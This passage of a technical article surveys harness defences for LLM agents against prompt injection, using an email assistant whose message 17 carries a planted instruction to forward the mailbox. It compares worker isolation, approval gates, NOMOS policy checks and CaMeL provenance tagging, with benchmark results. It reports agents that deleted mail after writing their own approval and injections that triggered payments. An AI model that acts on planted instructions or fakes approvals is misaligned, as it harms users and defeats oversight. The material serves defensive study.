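A harness can also reduce how much hostile text the main model reads. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool call to a worker with its own context. The worker reads the raw result and returns only the fields the main agent asked for, after ordinary code has checked their format. For message 17, the email assistant might receive a sender, a date and the category "invoice", while the planted instruction to forward the mailbox stays in the worker's context.

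On AgentDojo, 2.19% of attacks succeeded with this isolation alone. Adding checks on the workers' further tool calls and a step that cleans suspicious text lowered this to 0.78%. Without attacks, the full system completed 64.4% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent, so the protection did not measurably reduce task completion there. On a second benchmark, 4.25% of attacks succeeded.

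Wen and colleagues argue that isolation works because an injection normally stays in the history, and the model rereads it before every later step. In undefended runs with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the injection came in the first tool result, 15% in the second, 6% in the third and never in the fourth. That fits their explanation, but an agent that reads an injection early also has more steps left in which to act on it.

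Splitting ten years of mail into ten sessions would also limit how long a hostile message stayed in the context and reduce the number of compactions. Wen and colleagues' undefended agents completed 44% of short tasks and 19% of long ones. Long tasks are often harder too, so splitting them up would probably recover only part of that gap. Within one session, a harness can clear old tool results instead of summarising the history. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test on programming tasks in which this solved as many problems at lower cost.

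Both approaches require more copies of the landlord rule, one for every new session and one for every worker that can change the mailbox. The fields a worker returns can also mislead the main agent. A worker might label the landlord's message a newsletter, and if the format allows free text, such as a subject line, an injection could reach the main agent that way.

### Asking a person

An approval gate blocks a tool call until a person confirms it, regardless of the model's output. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, some agents deleted email while still asking for permission or after writing the approval themselves. An approval gate would have blocked those deletions. It would also have prevented unapproved deletions from Yue's inbox, whether or not compaction caused them.

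The confirmation must apply to particular messages. If the harness stores only that the user said yes, the assistant could treat last month's approval to delete 40 newsletters as permission to delete something else. Shah and Kathrotia also warn that an agent that retries a step, delegates it or resumes after a crash can use one approval several times. The harness should therefore count each use in a store outside the conversation.

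*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) requires a separate confirmation for each change and a new one for each retry. For the newsletters, the user would have to confirm 40 times. A developer could instead let the user approve a fixed list of 40 message identifiers at once. This choice affects the number of violations counted as well as convenience. In an airline test, an undefended agent broke the encoded rules in 66% of its changes if each change needed its own confirmation, and in 37% if one confirmation could cover a batch that the agent had announced.

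People may approve requests without reading them. They may also approve the wrong action if the model writes the description, so the harness should show the senders and subjects from the mail server. A user who sees "invoice" next to message 17 at least has a chance to notice the mistake.

### Checking tool calls in code

NOMOS turns a written policy into checks that run without a person or a model. A model reads the policy once and proposes rules from a fixed vocabulary. Ordinary code then rejects or repairs rules that could not work, and a small program tests each tool call against the remaining rules in microseconds. The program takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent's claim that the user approved something has no effect.

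For the email assistant, the program could block delete_mail unless the user had confirmed the listed messages, and block any change to a message whose sender is the landlord. The first rule blocks the deletion if no confirmation is recorded, but the second allows the change if no sender is recorded, because nothing shows that the message is the landlord's. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer the "block unless" form for confirmations and permissions.

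In the airline test, the share of changes that broke an encoded rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and in a retail test it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent also completed more tasks on a single attempt (48% instead of 39%), but the gain was statistically clear only when the agent had to succeed in two to four repeated attempts. When the program blocks a call, the agent receives the rule as an error message and can try something else. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that short handwritten checks can improve both task success and safety.

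Yu and colleagues also tested prompt injections in AgentDojo's banking tasks. The comparison includes Progent, which derives its permissions from the user's request.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic permissions | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 70.8% |

There were only 16 ordinary tasks, so the 8-point gap between NOMOS and Progent could be chance. Injections also had some effect despite the zero. In 8 of 288 runs, an injection led the agent to pay someone already in the user's transaction history. With a different model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250 of the benchmark's money. The program treated any payment to a known payee as one the user had requested.

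Stricter rules block more legitimate work. In one banking task, the agent must pay a bill whose account number appears only in the bill, and NOMOS blocks the payment because the user never named that account. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Yu and colleagues replaced a rule that never took effect with a broader one that did. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 runs to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 57% to 14%.

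### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works. Suppose the email assistant's user asks it to send last month's invoices to the accountant:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to find the invoices, look up the accountant's address and send the files.
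2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and extracts the values the program needs.
3. The software running the program tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

The instruction in message 17 cannot add a step, because the planning model never reads it. If the accountant's address came from a stranger's email, the address's tag would show that, and the policy could block sending the invoices there. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites an altered recipient as an example of what CaMeL blocks, and reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in AgentDojo.

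CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in its main test, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. Yu and colleagues report that the loss ranged from 3 to 32 points across six model configurations. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Some requests, such as "deal with whatever came in today", will remain difficult because the steps depend on the mail, which the planner cannot read.

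Source tags are also a poor defence against a forgotten rule. If the planning model never received the landlord rule, it could write a program that files the landlord's messages with everything else. The program would not depend on a hostile email, so a policy that checked only for untrusted data would allow it. Compaction also complicates source tagging. Shah and Kathrotia note that if a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything it covers, a single email marks the whole summary as untrusted. The harness would then have to summarise the user's messages separately or track the source of each claim.

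### Rules the checker doesn't have

Some instructions are too vague to encode. A user who says "delete anything obviously outdated" might mean expired offers but not an old flight booking needed for a tax return. Code can approximate this with an age limit and a list of senders, but it will enforce the approximation even where it is wrong. A model that reads the conversation can judge such cases more flexibly, but an attacker may be able to influence it. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, such a checker did about as well as NOMOS but made each run 74% longer, and with a smaller local model it did significantly worse.

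Even a precise rule can change meaning when a model translates it. One company policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are appropriate. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying recorded sessions, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Another proposed rule blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer, including the tools needed for authentication. In a test without the structural checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

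Other rules never reach the checker. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from only 6 of 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of 12 sections of the retail policy. Its violation rates, including the 2.6%, count only violations of clauses encoded in the researchers' reference rules. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of instruction files for agents in which 84 to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. A deterministic checker gives consistent answers, but that does not prove its policy is complete (*ToolGuardian*, 2026).

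*Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a checker can correctly apply the policies it receives and still allow a forbidden action. One policy permits the action and another forbids it, but the surrounding software passes on only the first, so the checker returns "allow". This could happen to the email assistant if the user's employer required staff to keep invoices for seven years. If the software loaded only the user's own rules, the checker would approve the deletion of message 17 as soon as the user confirmed it.

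The harness can guard against this by keeping a separate list of the policies that must be present and refusing the action if one is missing. That list cannot be built from the policies that loaded, and no check will catch a policy that the list's author left out. The landlord rule is easy to leave out because the user typed it in a chat. Unless the harness copies it into the checker's rules, the checker will not block the assistant from moving the landlord's mail, and the only protection is the sentence in the assistant's context.
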